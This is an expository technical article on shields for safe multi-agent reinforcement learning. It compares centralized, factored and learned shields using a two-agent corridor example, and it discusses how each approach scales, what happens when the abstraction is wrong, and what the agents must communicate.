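# Centralized, factored and decentralized shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning

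## What a shield does, and what changes when there are several agents

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to maximize its total reward.

An agent that learns by trying actions will also try harmful ones. A shield prevents this by blocking or replacing any action after which a safety violation could no longer be ruled out. Engineers compute the shield before training starts, from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. Shields were first used to guard reactive systems, which are control software that responds continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018)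 brought them into reinforcement learning, for a single agent. When there are several agents, an action that is harmless on its own can cause a collision because of what another agent does at the same time.

The obvious alternative to a shield is to penalize accidents in the reward, but the agent can still have accidents during training. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a slippery grid beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into the lava. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar comparison with a delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second, hostile drone. The unshielded drone eventually learned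 to avoid collisions, while the shielded drone never collided and reached about the same reward in a fraction of the time. But the shield handled the hard part of that task, which was avoiding the other drone, so the speed-up may not carry over to tasks that are hard for other reasons.

### Several learners in one environment

The usual model for several agents learning at once is the Markov game. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the first work to extend shields to such games, define it as a tuple $(N, S, \{A^i\}, P, \{R^i\}, \gamma)$. Here $N$ is the set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$, and $S$ is the set of states, which every agent can observe. Agent $i$ has its own set of actions $A^i$. A joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ consists of one action from each agent, all in the same time step. The transition function $P$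 gives the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R^i(s, a, s')$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives when this happens. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

With one agent, this is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In a fully cooperative team, all agents try to maximize the same return.

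The next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action. An agent's reward for an action therefore depends on the other agents' policies, which change as those agents learn. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that converges for a single agent still converges under a fixed shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. For teams, there is mostly no convergence guarantee, with or without a shield. The shield's safety guarantee, however, does not depend on how well the agents learn.

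### From a safety rule to a winning region

The safety rule, or safety specification, is usually a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The operator $\Box$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so $\Box\neg\mathit{unsafe}$ means that the system never enters an unsafe state. A formula is a safety specification if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because no finite delay proves that the drone will never arrive.

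Every LTL safety specification can be translated into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states whose next state depends on its current state and the events of each time step. It stays in accepting states as long as the specification holds. The rule "always not unsafe" needs only two states, one for "no violation so far" and one for "violation". Other rules need extra states to keep track of past events. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so the automaton has to count the seconds.

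The automaton encodes the rule but not how the environment behaves, so the designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. At each step the abstraction outputs a label, which is the shield's only information about the current state. If the rule is about collisions, the label may give the agents' relative positions and leave out their goals, their rewards and most of the scenery. The abstraction can be much smaller than the real environment, but it has to allow for everything that can happen there.

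The automaton and the abstraction together form a safety game with two players. One player is the agent, or the whole team, and the other is the environment, which stands for everything the agents do not control. In each round the environment picks a label, the team responds with an action, and the two choices determine the next game state. The team wins if the play stays in safe states forever. The game does not include probabilities, so a one-in-a-million gust of wind counts as much as a likely one. This makes the guarantee absolute, but it sometimes makes the shield very cautious.

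The states from which the team can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, form the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to find it by working backwards:

1. Start with the set of unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action leaves the environment some reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add. The states outside the set are the winning region.

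This takes time linear in the size of the game graph. In the drone example, one cell lies beside a building, and the wind can push the drone diagonally. Both of the drone's moves from that cell can end in a collision with the building, so the cell belongs to the set even though a drone there has not hit anything yet.

This is why a shield looks ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. A component that blocked only the last metre of driving would be useless, because the car must brake long before it gets there. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives a similar example. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but will crash if it is moving fast, so position alone is not enough to tell whether a crash can still be avoided.

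The water tank example shows how a shield looks ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The whole game has 602 states.

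Once the winning region $W$ is known, the shield is little more than a lookup. In game state $g$ with label $l$ it permits the actions

$$\{a \mid \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where $\delta$ gives the next game state. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that this blocks no more than it must. For each blocked action there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction, in which taking the action would carry a nonzero probability of a later violation no matter how the agent behaved afterwards. The weak point is the phrase "consistent with the abstraction". Their game counts any play in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the agent, so if the model is wrong about something that matters, the guarantee is gone.

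### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-posed shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it preemptive) gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice, lets a safe action through, and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. Both are built from the same game and the same winning region, and they differ mainly in what the agent can learn from.

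With a pre-posed shield, the agent picks from a list of allowed actions and the environment executes that choice, so it is simple to match the reward to the action. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, called an action mask, and only some common algorithms have versions that do.

A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished learning. During training, when the agent chooses $a$ and the shield executes $a'$ instead, the reward $r$ comes from $a'$, so the agent needs a rule for what to record for $a$. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options. The agent can record a punishment for $a$, and so learn to avoid it without ever executing it, or it can credit $a$ with the reward $r$. With the second option, it may go on choosing $a$ forever, which is harmless as long as the shield keeps correcting it. The shield is still needed after training with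 either option. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train on two records for each correction: the real one, with $a'$ and $r$, and a synthetic one in which $a$ leads to the same next state but earns $r$ plus a negative penalty.

The evidence on which arrangement learns better comes mostly from single agents. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared masking, replacement, and a third method that substitutes the nearest safe action, on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement did best on average over five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for each correction improved training further. This evidence is limited, because it comes from two small control tasks, each with only one agent.

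### Two agents in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain their shields with an example small enough to check by hand. A blue agent and an orange agent stand in a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. At each step, each agent moves left, stays or moves right. An agent earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for a collision. The agents must never share a cell or swap cells.

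The label is the distance $d$, the blue agent's cell number minus the orange agent's. If blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, then $d = -1$. Writing joint actions with blue's move first, the rule becomes

$$\Box\neg\big(d = 0 \;\lor\; (d = -1 \land a \in U) \;\lor\; (d = 1 \land a \in U')\big),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and". The set $U$ contains (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay), and $U'$ is its mirror image for the case where blue stands on the right. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, the nine joint actions turn out like this:

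| | orange: left | orange: stay | orange: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **blue: left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **blue: stay** | both in cell 3 | safe | safe |
| **blue: right** | swap | both in cell 4 | safe |

Whether the blue agent can safely move right depends on the orange agent's move. Moving right is safe if orange also moves right, and a violation otherwise.

(The distance is a good enough label only if an agent at the end of the corridor cannot try to walk into the wall. If orange could choose "right" in cell 6 and stay where it was, then (right, right) would bring blue from cell 5 into the same cell, and the label would look no different from the harmless case in the table.)

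Giving each agent its own single-agent shield, with the other agent counted as part of the environment, fails completely in the corridor, although the drone demonstration treated its second drone this way. Suppose orange starts to the right of blue and keeps walking left. Blue cannot get past, runs out of room at cell 1, and collides or swaps with orange on the next step whatever it does. If orange starts on the left and keeps walking right, the same thing happens at cell 6. Every position is therefore losing for blue, and no shield exists. As a team, the two agents can easily stay safe, since both can always stay put. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) makes the general point that a method that treats teammates' choices as arbitrary has to rule out all behaviour that is safe only through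 coordination.

So the agents have to count as one side in the game, or at least be able to rely on one another. There are several ways to arrange this, and three questions to ask about each.

The numbers of joint positions and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents in the corridor have 36 joint positions and 9 joint actions, while ten would have about 60 million joint positions and 59,049 joint actions. A good abstraction reduces the number of positions, but each additional agent still triples the number of joint actions.

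Shielding several agents can require communication before they act. In the table, blue may move right only if orange also moves right in the same step. A shield that permits this pair of moves while leaving both agents their other moves must therefore receive both choices before either agent acts. This is easy in a simulator but much harder for robots with a slow or unreliable radio link.

Shields also differ in how much safe behaviour they forbid. The agents would not need to exchange messages if each made only moves that are safe whatever the other does. But then blue could only move left and orange could only move right. This would leave just one of the six safe joint actions, and the pair could no longer walk down the corridor together.

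## Building one shield for the whole team

The most direct way to put the agents on one side of the game is to treat the team as a single agent whose action is the joint action. The centralized shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues does this with a post-posed shield that checks the joint action as a whole. It is constructed in the same way as a single-agent shield, with joint actions in place of individual actions. With a team, though, the designer also has to decide which agent the shield should correct, and the game becomes much larger.

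### From two automata to a shield

The designer first chooses a function $f: S \to L$ that turns each joint state into a label. In the corridor, $f$ turns two cell numbers into a distance. A label $l$ and a joint action $a$ together form one input symbol, and two automata read the same sequence of symbols. The rest of the construction goes as follows:

1. The designer writes the abstraction automaton. Its state $q^e$ tracks the situation in the environment, such as the current distance, and its transition function $\delta^e$ gives the next state for each label and joint action.
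2. A translation program turns the LTL formula into the specification automaton. Its state $q^s$ records whether the rule still holds, and its transition function is $\delta^s$.
3. The product of the two automata is the safety game. A game state is a pair $g = (q^e, q^s)$, and both halves move at once:

$$\delta\big((q^e, q^s), l, a\big) = \big(\delta^e(q^e, (l, a)),\; \delta^s(q^s, (l, a))\big).$$

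4. A solver works backwards from the unsafe game states and finds the winning region $W$. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used an existing synthesis tool called Slugs.
5. The winning region becomes a Mealy machine, which is an automaton that produces an output at every step. Its input is the label and the proposed joint action, and its output is the joint action that the team executes:

$$\lambda(g, (l, a)) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(g, l, a) \in W, \\ \bar{a} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

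where $\bar{a}$ is a replacement with $\delta(g, l, \bar{a}) \in W$. The machine then updates its own state using the executed action, not the proposed one.

(The 2021 paper defines the safe game states by the specification alone. Read literally, this would let the environment win immediately by announcing $d = 0$, wherever the agents really are. The environment therefore has to be limited to labels that the abstraction allows, as in the single-agent construction.)

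ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of a team of search-and-rescue robots, whose designers could build the abstraction from low-resolution satellite images. This abstraction would be too crude for planning the mission, so the agents would still have to learn what the terrain is really like.

The shield's correctness follows by induction. Suppose the game starts in $W$. The solver constructs $W$ so that from any state in it, whatever label arrives, at least one joint action keeps the game in $W$. The shield outputs only such actions, so the game never leaves $W$. Every state in $W$ is safe, so the specification automaton stays in its accepting states and the rule holds at every step. This argument assumes that the shield receives only labels that the abstraction allows.

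### Correcting as little as possible

A shield could keep the corridor safe by making every agent stand still, but the agents would then learn nothing. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore require minimal interference, meaning that the shield corrects a joint action only when safety requires it, and then changes the actions of as few agents as possible.

The first requirement predates shielded learning. *Shield Synthesis* (2015), on shields for reactive systems, requires that small violations cause only small changes in the output. It also proves that an optimal shield never changes the output while a violation can still be avoided.

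The second requirement only makes sense for a team, and more than one correction can satisfy it. Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, and they propose (stay, left). The shield in the 2021 example replaces this with (stay, stay), which changes one agent's action. But (stay, right) and (left, left) are also safe, and each also changes only one action.

The choice matters because every agent whose action the shield changes receives a fixed penalty, −1 in this example, in addition to its ordinary reward. With (stay, stay), orange receives the penalty for trying to walk into blue's cell, while with (left, left), blue would receive it for standing still. So the shield may penalize an agent that didn't cause the problem.

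Now suppose the two neighbours try to swap cells by proposing (right, left). The only safe corrections that change a single action are (left, left) and (right, right), because stopping only one agent leads to a collision. Stopping both with (stay, stay), as most people would, changes two actions, so the shield has to turn one agent around instead. Counting the corrected agents is a rather crude measure of interference.

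*Synthesis of Minimum-Cost Shields for Multi-agent Systems* (Dimitrova, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of correction as an optimization problem, with a cost for each way of interfering. Könighofer's slides on the same work, *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019), list a cost that counts corrections and costs that differ from agent to agent. With the second kind, a designer could assign a higher cost to diverting a drone that is carrying a heavy load. The slides also describe fair shields, which avoid correcting the same agent repeatedly. A fair shield needs extra states to keep track of past corrections.

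Dimitrova and colleagues tested their shields on drones in a simulated warehouse that followed planned missions and did not learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues judged that the method did not carry over directly to learning agents, but their second requirement is the same idea as the counting cost.

### Solving the corridor

The corridor game is small enough to solve by hand. Count a move to the left as −1, staying as 0 and a move to the right as +1. If blue makes move $m_b$ and orange makes move $m_o$, the distance changes from $d$ to

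$$d' = d + m_b - m_o.$$

The solver starts with the game states in which the specification automaton has already recorded a violation. It then adds the state in which the distance is 0 but no violation is recorded yet, because the next label must be $d = 0$, which the rule forbids whatever the agents do. In the following round the solver adds nothing, because from every other distance the agents can choose (stay, stay) and keep the distance unchanged. The winning region therefore consists of all states with a nonzero distance and no recorded violation.

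With blue on the left, the shield blocks these joint actions:

| Distance $d$ | Empty cells between the agents | Blocked joint actions | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | (stay, left), (right, left), (right, stay) | 6 of 9 |
| −2 | 1 | (right, left) | 8 of 9 |
| −3, −4 or −5 | 2 or more | none | 9 of 9 |

With blue on the right, the table is the mirror image.

The row for $d = -2$ is where solving the game makes a difference. If blue moves right and orange moves left, both will be in the cell between them at the next step, since $-2 + 1 - (-1) = 0$. The safety rule lists forbidden moves for agents in neighbouring cells, but none for agents two cells apart, so a component that only checked the current label and proposed moves against the rule would allow (right, left).

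The rule is also longer than it needs to be. At $d = -1$, the moves (stay, left) and (right, stay) both lead to distance 0, so the solver would exclude them even if the rule didn't. But the rule must forbid the swap explicitly, because the distance goes from −1 to 1 and is never 0 at a time step. If the designer forgot to forbid it, the shield would let the agents pass through each other.

### How fast the game grows

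On a two-dimensional grid, each agent usually has five moves: up, down, left, right and stay. The table shows the effect for a team on a 10-by-10 grid if the label gives every agent's cell.

| Agents | Joint actions | Joint positions | Positions × actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 100 million | about 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10²⁰ | about 10²⁷ |

The last column is roughly the number of transitions the solver has to consider, and the solver's running time grows in proportion to it. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. Ten agents on this small grid far exceed that limit.

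In practice, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not synthesize a centralized shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, although each shield they did obtain took less than two minutes. Melcer and colleagues built centralized shields for two agents as the starting point for their 2022 decentralized ones. Their grid-map shield took about five minutes to compute and had 71,130 states when it came out of the synthesis tool.

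Agents in their second environment had momentum, meaning that each action was added to the agent's previous movement. The shield for this environment had 170,348 states. The environment's label gives only the agents' relative positions, so the shield has to compute their relative velocity from successive labels and needs states to store it. Both counts include duplicate and unreachable states, which Melcer and colleagues removed afterwards. Removing them makes a shield easier to store and use, but this can only be done once the solver has finished.

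Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) give a more pessimistic estimate in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. They call centralized synthesis intractable beyond four agents on a 5-by-5 grid, and estimate that the game graph for five agents on that grid has about 10²² vertices. Five agents on 25 cells have fewer than 10 million joint positions, so most of that size must come from something else, likely the agents' planned paths. With three agents on a 3-by-3 grid, increasing the look-ahead from five steps to ten raises the estimate from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁰ vertices. These estimates are therefore a poor guide to simpler games that track only the agents' current positions.

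Raju and colleagues avoid the large game. Nearby agents exchange their planned paths, and if two paths conflict, the lower-priority agent searches for a new one. With 50 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, resolving a detected collision took between 1.67 and 83.5 seconds in total. But this method only enforces rules that each group of communicating agents can enforce by itself, and it requires agents to know their next few moves in advance, which a learning agent that picks one action at a time does not.

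### One shield for several maps

A better label can make the game much smaller. On a 10-by-23 map, two agents have up to 52,900 joint positions but at most 855 relative positions, and a rule about collisions needs only the relative positions. Melcer and colleagues used these as the label, which also let them use one shield for all four of their maps, from 8 by 10 to 10 by 23. After the clean-up, each label belonged to only one state of this shield, so much of its original size was redundant.

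The shared shield permits 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the one for the environment with momentum permits 21.67. These averages weight every shield state equally, including those in which the agents are far apart and nothing needs blocking. They are therefore not a good measure of how often the shield interferes when two agents must pass each other in a narrow passage.

Relative positions do not solve the scaling problem, however. A label that gives positions relative to the first agent omits only that agent's position, so the reduction is large for a team of two but small for a team of ten. Using relative positions also does not reduce the number of joint actions.

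### When the abstraction is wrong

A label that works on every map has no information about walls, so the problem at the ends of the corridor comes back. With blue in cell 1 and orange in cell 2, the shield permits (left, left), because in the model both moves succeed and the distance stays at −1. In the real corridor, the wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue.

The shield could cause this collision itself. If the agents in cells 1 and 2 try to swap, (left, left) is one of the two corrections that change only one agent's action. A shield that picks it turns blue towards the wall and lets orange follow.

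There are two obvious repairs:

- The designer can let the environment decide in each step whether a move succeeds. Then (left, left) and (right, right) are both unsafe for neighbours, because the agent in front might get stuck. Only four of the nine joint actions remain at $d = -1$, and two neighbours can no longer walk together anywhere in the corridor, even far from a wall.
- The designer can put the cell numbers into the label. Then the shield blocks (left, left) for neighbours only when the front agent is at the wall. But the label now has 36 possible values instead of 11, and the shield fits only this corridor.

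The first repair makes the shield less permissive, and the second makes it larger and less reusable. Both repairs are easy, but the problem is harder to notice, because the synthesis tool solves the wrong game without reporting an error and the correctness proof still goes through. A running system could check each new label against those the abstraction allows and raise an alarm if it doesn't match, but in this example the alarm would come when orange is already in cell 1.

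Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their abstractions, "each containing subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones, and they warn against relying too much on an abstraction that may not match the environment. They were working with small two-agent simulations, one of which they had designed themselves, and accurate abstractions are probably no easier to write for physical robots.

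### Learning the shield from collisions

Writing a model is error-prone, so one could try to learn the shield instead. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither a model nor a safety specification. After each joint action, the agents find out only whether it caused a violation.

Each agent $i$ has a neural network that gives each of the agent's actions a score $F_i(s, a^i)$ between 0 and 1. The agent may take any action that scores above a threshold, which Melcer and colleagues set to 0.5. The networks work as a shield only if every agent always has at least one permitted action and every combination of permitted actions is safe.

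The first condition holds by construction. The network divides all of an agent's scores by the highest one, so the best action always scores exactly 1. For the second condition, the method combines the individual scores into a joint score,

$$F(s, a) = \max\Big(D(s, a),\; \min_i F_i(s, a^i)\Big),$$

where $D$ is another network, which takes the whole joint action as input. Training pushes $F$ towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards 0.01 for those that caused a violation. After a collision, the smallest of the individual scores therefore has to fall. Once it is below the threshold, at least one of the agents involved can no longer take its part of that joint action.

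The network $D$ handles cases like the corridor. When blue is directly to the left of orange, (right, right) is safe but (right, stay) is not. To let orange stay, blue's "right" needs a low score. The minimum of the individual scores is then low for (right, right) too, even though it is safe. $D$ can supply the missing high value, so that training does not push blue's score back up. Another training term discourages $D$ from doing this where the individual scores are already high enough.

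Melcer and colleagues proved that if $F$ matches the true outcome for every state and joint action, then every combination of permitted actions is safe. Unlike a synthesized shield, which is safe whenever its model is right, a learned shield is safe only where its training succeeded, and the method has no step that checks this. The agents also have to cause some violations to learn what a violation is. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it removes one of the main reasons for using a shield, safety during training.

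The method does not look ahead either. It assumes that every state has at least one safe joint action, which excludes cases like the car already too close to the cliff to brake. Melcer and colleagues suggest that a future version could also treat actions leading to such states as violations. The method also assumes that every agent observes the full state.

Learning a shield and a policy at the same time causes another problem, because the set of permitted actions keeps changing during training. Melcer and colleagues saw policies in which the most likely action was about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next one. If the shield then blocked that action, the next update to the policy network became so large that training broke down. They solved this by limiting how far apart the action probabilities could get.

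They tested the method on one of the earlier grid maps and on two small kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with two agents and ten training runs in each setting. They compared agents with learned shields to unshielded agents and to agents that received a large extra penalty for collisions. In all three settings, the shielded agents eventually reached zero unsafe actions per episode.

On the grid map, the shielded agents also earned the most reward. A collision ended the episode and each further step slightly reduced the reward, so agents first learned to crash into each other as soon as possible. The learned shield stopped this early on. In the kitchens, the agents with the extra penalty learned nothing useful, while the shielded agents earned almost as much as the unshielded ones, which kept colliding until late in training.

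For a team of ten agents with five moves each, the approach finds the permitted actions from only 50 individual scores, instead of checking almost 10 million joint actions. Each agent can also choose from its own list of permitted actions without consulting the others. But every experiment used only two agents, so it is unclear whether the networks would learn accurate scores for ten.

### What the agents must communicate

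In each time step, a centralized shield collects every agent's proposed action before any agent moves, checks the combination, and sends each agent the action to execute. The shield also needs the label, so it needs current information about where all the agents are. Raju and colleagues write that shields are usually assumed to be aware of all the agents and able to affect them instantaneously. Melcer and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that this assumption is unrealistic in many environments.

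A central shield needs little data. Ten agents send ten proposals and receive ten replies per step, each just the name of a move. But the whole team has to wait for its slowest connection. In return, as Adalat and colleagues note, a central shield can allow every safe joint action, so two neighbours in the corridor can still walk along together.

Agents still need to communicate when they use a pre-posed shield. The shield lists joint actions, so the blue agent cannot use an entry such as (right, right) without knowing what the orange agent will do.

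An agent also can't safely stay put when a message fails to arrive. If the shield approves (right, right) but the reply to orange gets lost, orange waits where it is while blue, which received its approval, moves right, into orange's cell.

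## Dividing the space among several shields

Two agents at opposite ends of a large map cannot collide in the next time step, but the game used to compute a centralized shield still includes every combination of their positions and moves. In the same 2021 paper that introduced the centralized shield, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried to avoid this waste by dividing the map into regions and building a smaller shield for each. Each factored shield checks only the agents that are in its region or about to enter it.

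A factored shield belongs to a region and has no fixed set of agents. Any agent can join it at the border and leave it again later. The designer computes all the shields before training starts, so each one has to allow for whichever agents turn up. This is possible because the designer fixes in advance how many agents a shield can handle at once, and the game has a place for each of them. (Some later papers, including the one by Adalat and colleagues, use "factorised" for shields that restrict each agent separately, which is a different idea.)

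### The game for one region

The construction is the same as for a centralized shield, except that the abstraction and the safety specification cover only one region. The label gives each agent's cell, or the symbol ∞ if the agent is somewhere else. There are also two new actions, "join" and "leave". If all agents have the same set of moves $A$ and the shield has places for $m$ agents, its joint actions are

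$$A_i = \big(A \cup \{\text{join}, \text{leave}\}\big)^m.$$

In the corridor, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use one shield for cells 1 to 3 and another for cells 4 to 6. With two agents, each shield has 16 labels and 25 joint actions, so the two games together have 2 × 16 × 25 = 800 combinations. A single game with both cell numbers in the label has 36 labels and 9 joint actions, or 324 combinations, so dividing such a short corridor makes the problem bigger.

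The division pays off in larger spaces. This table counts the combinations of labels and joint actions for a corridor of 60 cells, either under one shield or under 20 shields of three cells each:

| Agents | One shield | 20 shields, places for the whole team | 20 shields, three places each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 million | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | about 1 billion | 3.2 million | 160,000 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10²² | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 160,000 |

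If each shield has places for the whole team, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents, only more slowly. If the designer limits the number of places, it depends only on the number of regions. But an agent that asks to join also needs a place, because the shield has to check its request together with the other agents' moves. A shield with three places can therefore handle two agents inside and one at the border. It would presumably have to refuse a fourth without checking whether there was room in the cells.

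Small regions also make it practical to include cell numbers in the label, so the shield can account for walls. The centralized shield that used only the distance between the agents could not account for them.

In the corridor, an agent joining the left-hand shield can only arrive in cell 3, but on a grid, an agent can enter a 3-by-3 block through any of its eight outer cells, and the label "join" does not specify which. Either the label has to include the cell where the agent is waiting, or the shield has to account for an arrival in any of the eight.

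### From proposed moves to executed moves

At each time step, the algorithm turns the agents' proposed moves into safe ones in three phases:

1. **Factorization.** The algorithm assigns each agent to the shield for its current region. If the agent's proposed move would cross a border, the algorithm also assigns it to the shield on the other side. It then renames the move: the old shield receives "leave" and the new one receives "join".
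2. **Shielding.** Each shield checks the combined actions of the agents assigned to it. It replaces unsafe actions with a default safe action, which in the corridor is "stay".
3. **Coordination.** For each agent at a border, the algorithm compares the outputs of the two shields. The agent may cross only if one shield has approved "leave" and the other has approved "join". Otherwise it takes the default action.

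An agent whose final action differs from its proposal receives a fixed penalty, as with the centralized shield.

Suppose blue is in cell 3 and chooses to stay, while orange is in cell 4 and chooses to move left. The right-hand shield receives "leave" from orange and approves it. The left-hand shield receives (stay, join), which would put both agents in cell 3, and replaces it with (stay, stay). Orange needs both shields' approval to move, so it stays in cell 4. The centralized shield makes the same correction in this case.

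The two kinds of shield behave differently once there is a third agent. Suppose cells 1 to 3 are empty, orange is in cell 4, and a green agent is in cell 5. Both want to move left. The right-hand shield receives "leave" from orange and "left" from green. If it approved both and the left-hand shield then turned orange back, green would run into orange in cell 4. The right-hand shield doesn't have the other shield's decision yet, so it has to hold green back until orange has left. In this example the wait is unnecessary, since no agent in the left-hand region could block orange. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes the same situation and calls the result conservative behaviour.

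The precaution also prevents swaps across the border. If blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4 try to change places, the left-hand shield receives (leave, join). It rejects this combination because blue might be turned back, which would put both agents in cell 3, even though the resulting positions look harmless if both moves succeed.

The delay adds up when agents follow one another closely. Add a red agent in cell 6 and let all three agents move left until they are in cells 1, 2 and 3. The table lists the cells of orange, green and red after each step:

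| Step | Centralized shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 4 | | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | | 1, 2, 3 |

Green loses one step and red loses two. A tenth agent in the line would lose nine. In a longer corridor, the agents would cross the next border without further delay, because an empty cell would already separate each agent from the next.

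One could instead let green go ahead and deal with a refusal when it happens. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) describes a simulator that does this by making an agent wait if its move would cause a collision, then making any agent blocked by that wait do the same. Agents wait only when they need to, but one refusal can set off a chain of others, each of which requires another check before any agent can move. Factored shields need only one comparison per crossing, because every shield has already allowed for a refusal.

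### Why the shields are safe together

The safety proof of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues goes through the things that can happen in a time step.

When no agent crosses a border, each shield outputs a safe joint action for the agents in its own region, and together these form a safe joint action for the team. This assumes that the safety specification can be checked region by region. Collisions can be checked this way, since two agents collide only if they are in the same cell or swap cells. A rule such as "at most three agents in the whole team may move at once" cannot, because two shields could each approve two moves and the team would break the rule.

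When both shields approve an agent's crossing from one region to another, the old shield has found that the departure is safe for the agents that remain, and the new shield has found that the arrival is safe for the agents already there.

If an agent tries to cross into a new region and that region's shield blocks the move, the agent takes the default action and stays in its old region. The other agents there are still safe because their shield only approved moves that would be safe even if the departing agent had to stay, which is why green has to wait.

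The proof does not address the reverse case, in which the new shield approves the move but the old one blocks it. If the rule only forbids collisions, this is harmless, because the agent just leaves empty a cell that the new shield treated as occupied. But if the rule requires at least one guard in each region at all times, a shield might let one guard leave because another is about to enter. If the second guard's old shield then holds it back, the region is left empty. For rules like this, a shield would also have to allow for agents that fail to arrive.

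The argument depends on a default action that is always available, is safe for the agent that takes it, and keeps the agent in its region. In the corridor, "stay" meets these conditions because the shield prevents other agents from moving into the agent's cell.

The 2021 algorithm stops working when agents have momentum, because it involves the second shield only when an agent's next move would cross the border. In one environment that Xiao and colleagues used, actions control acceleration, so an agent that chooses "stay" continues at its current speed. They added a "brake" action, but a faster agent needs a longer distance to stop. It could reach the border, have its request refused, and slide across anyway. To prevent this, the shields would have to start negotiating while the agent still had room to brake.

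### What the agents and shields communicate

An agent in the middle of a region sends its position and proposed move to one shield and receives one reply. An agent that proposes to cross a border communicates with two shields, which must compare their decisions before it can move. All of this communication happens within a single time step. Agents in distant regions do not need to exchange information.

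This is less communication than a centralized shield needs, but it must happen just as quickly. The 2021 algorithm also takes the state and proposed actions of the whole team as input, so as written it is one central program. A designer could still run each shield on a separate computer in its own region. Melcer and colleagues also classify the 2021 approach as centralized.

A lost reply is less dangerous at a border crossing than during a move within a region, where it is as dangerous as under a centralized shield. If orange gets permission to cross but the reply is lost, orange stays in cell 4, and the right-hand shield has already kept green out of that cell.

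### Larger penalties did not prevent collisions

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield in 2021, mostly on four grid maps called ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. Two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. Each agent received 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 point for each valid move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent. An episode ended when both agents had reached their targets.

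The agents learned with two variants of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. In independent Q-learning, each agent treats the other as part of the environment. In CQ-learning, an agent usually decides by itself, but takes the other agent's state and actions into account where necessary. Each experiment consisted of ten independent runs with 1,000 training episodes, followed by ten evaluation episodes in which agents still explored 5% of the time.

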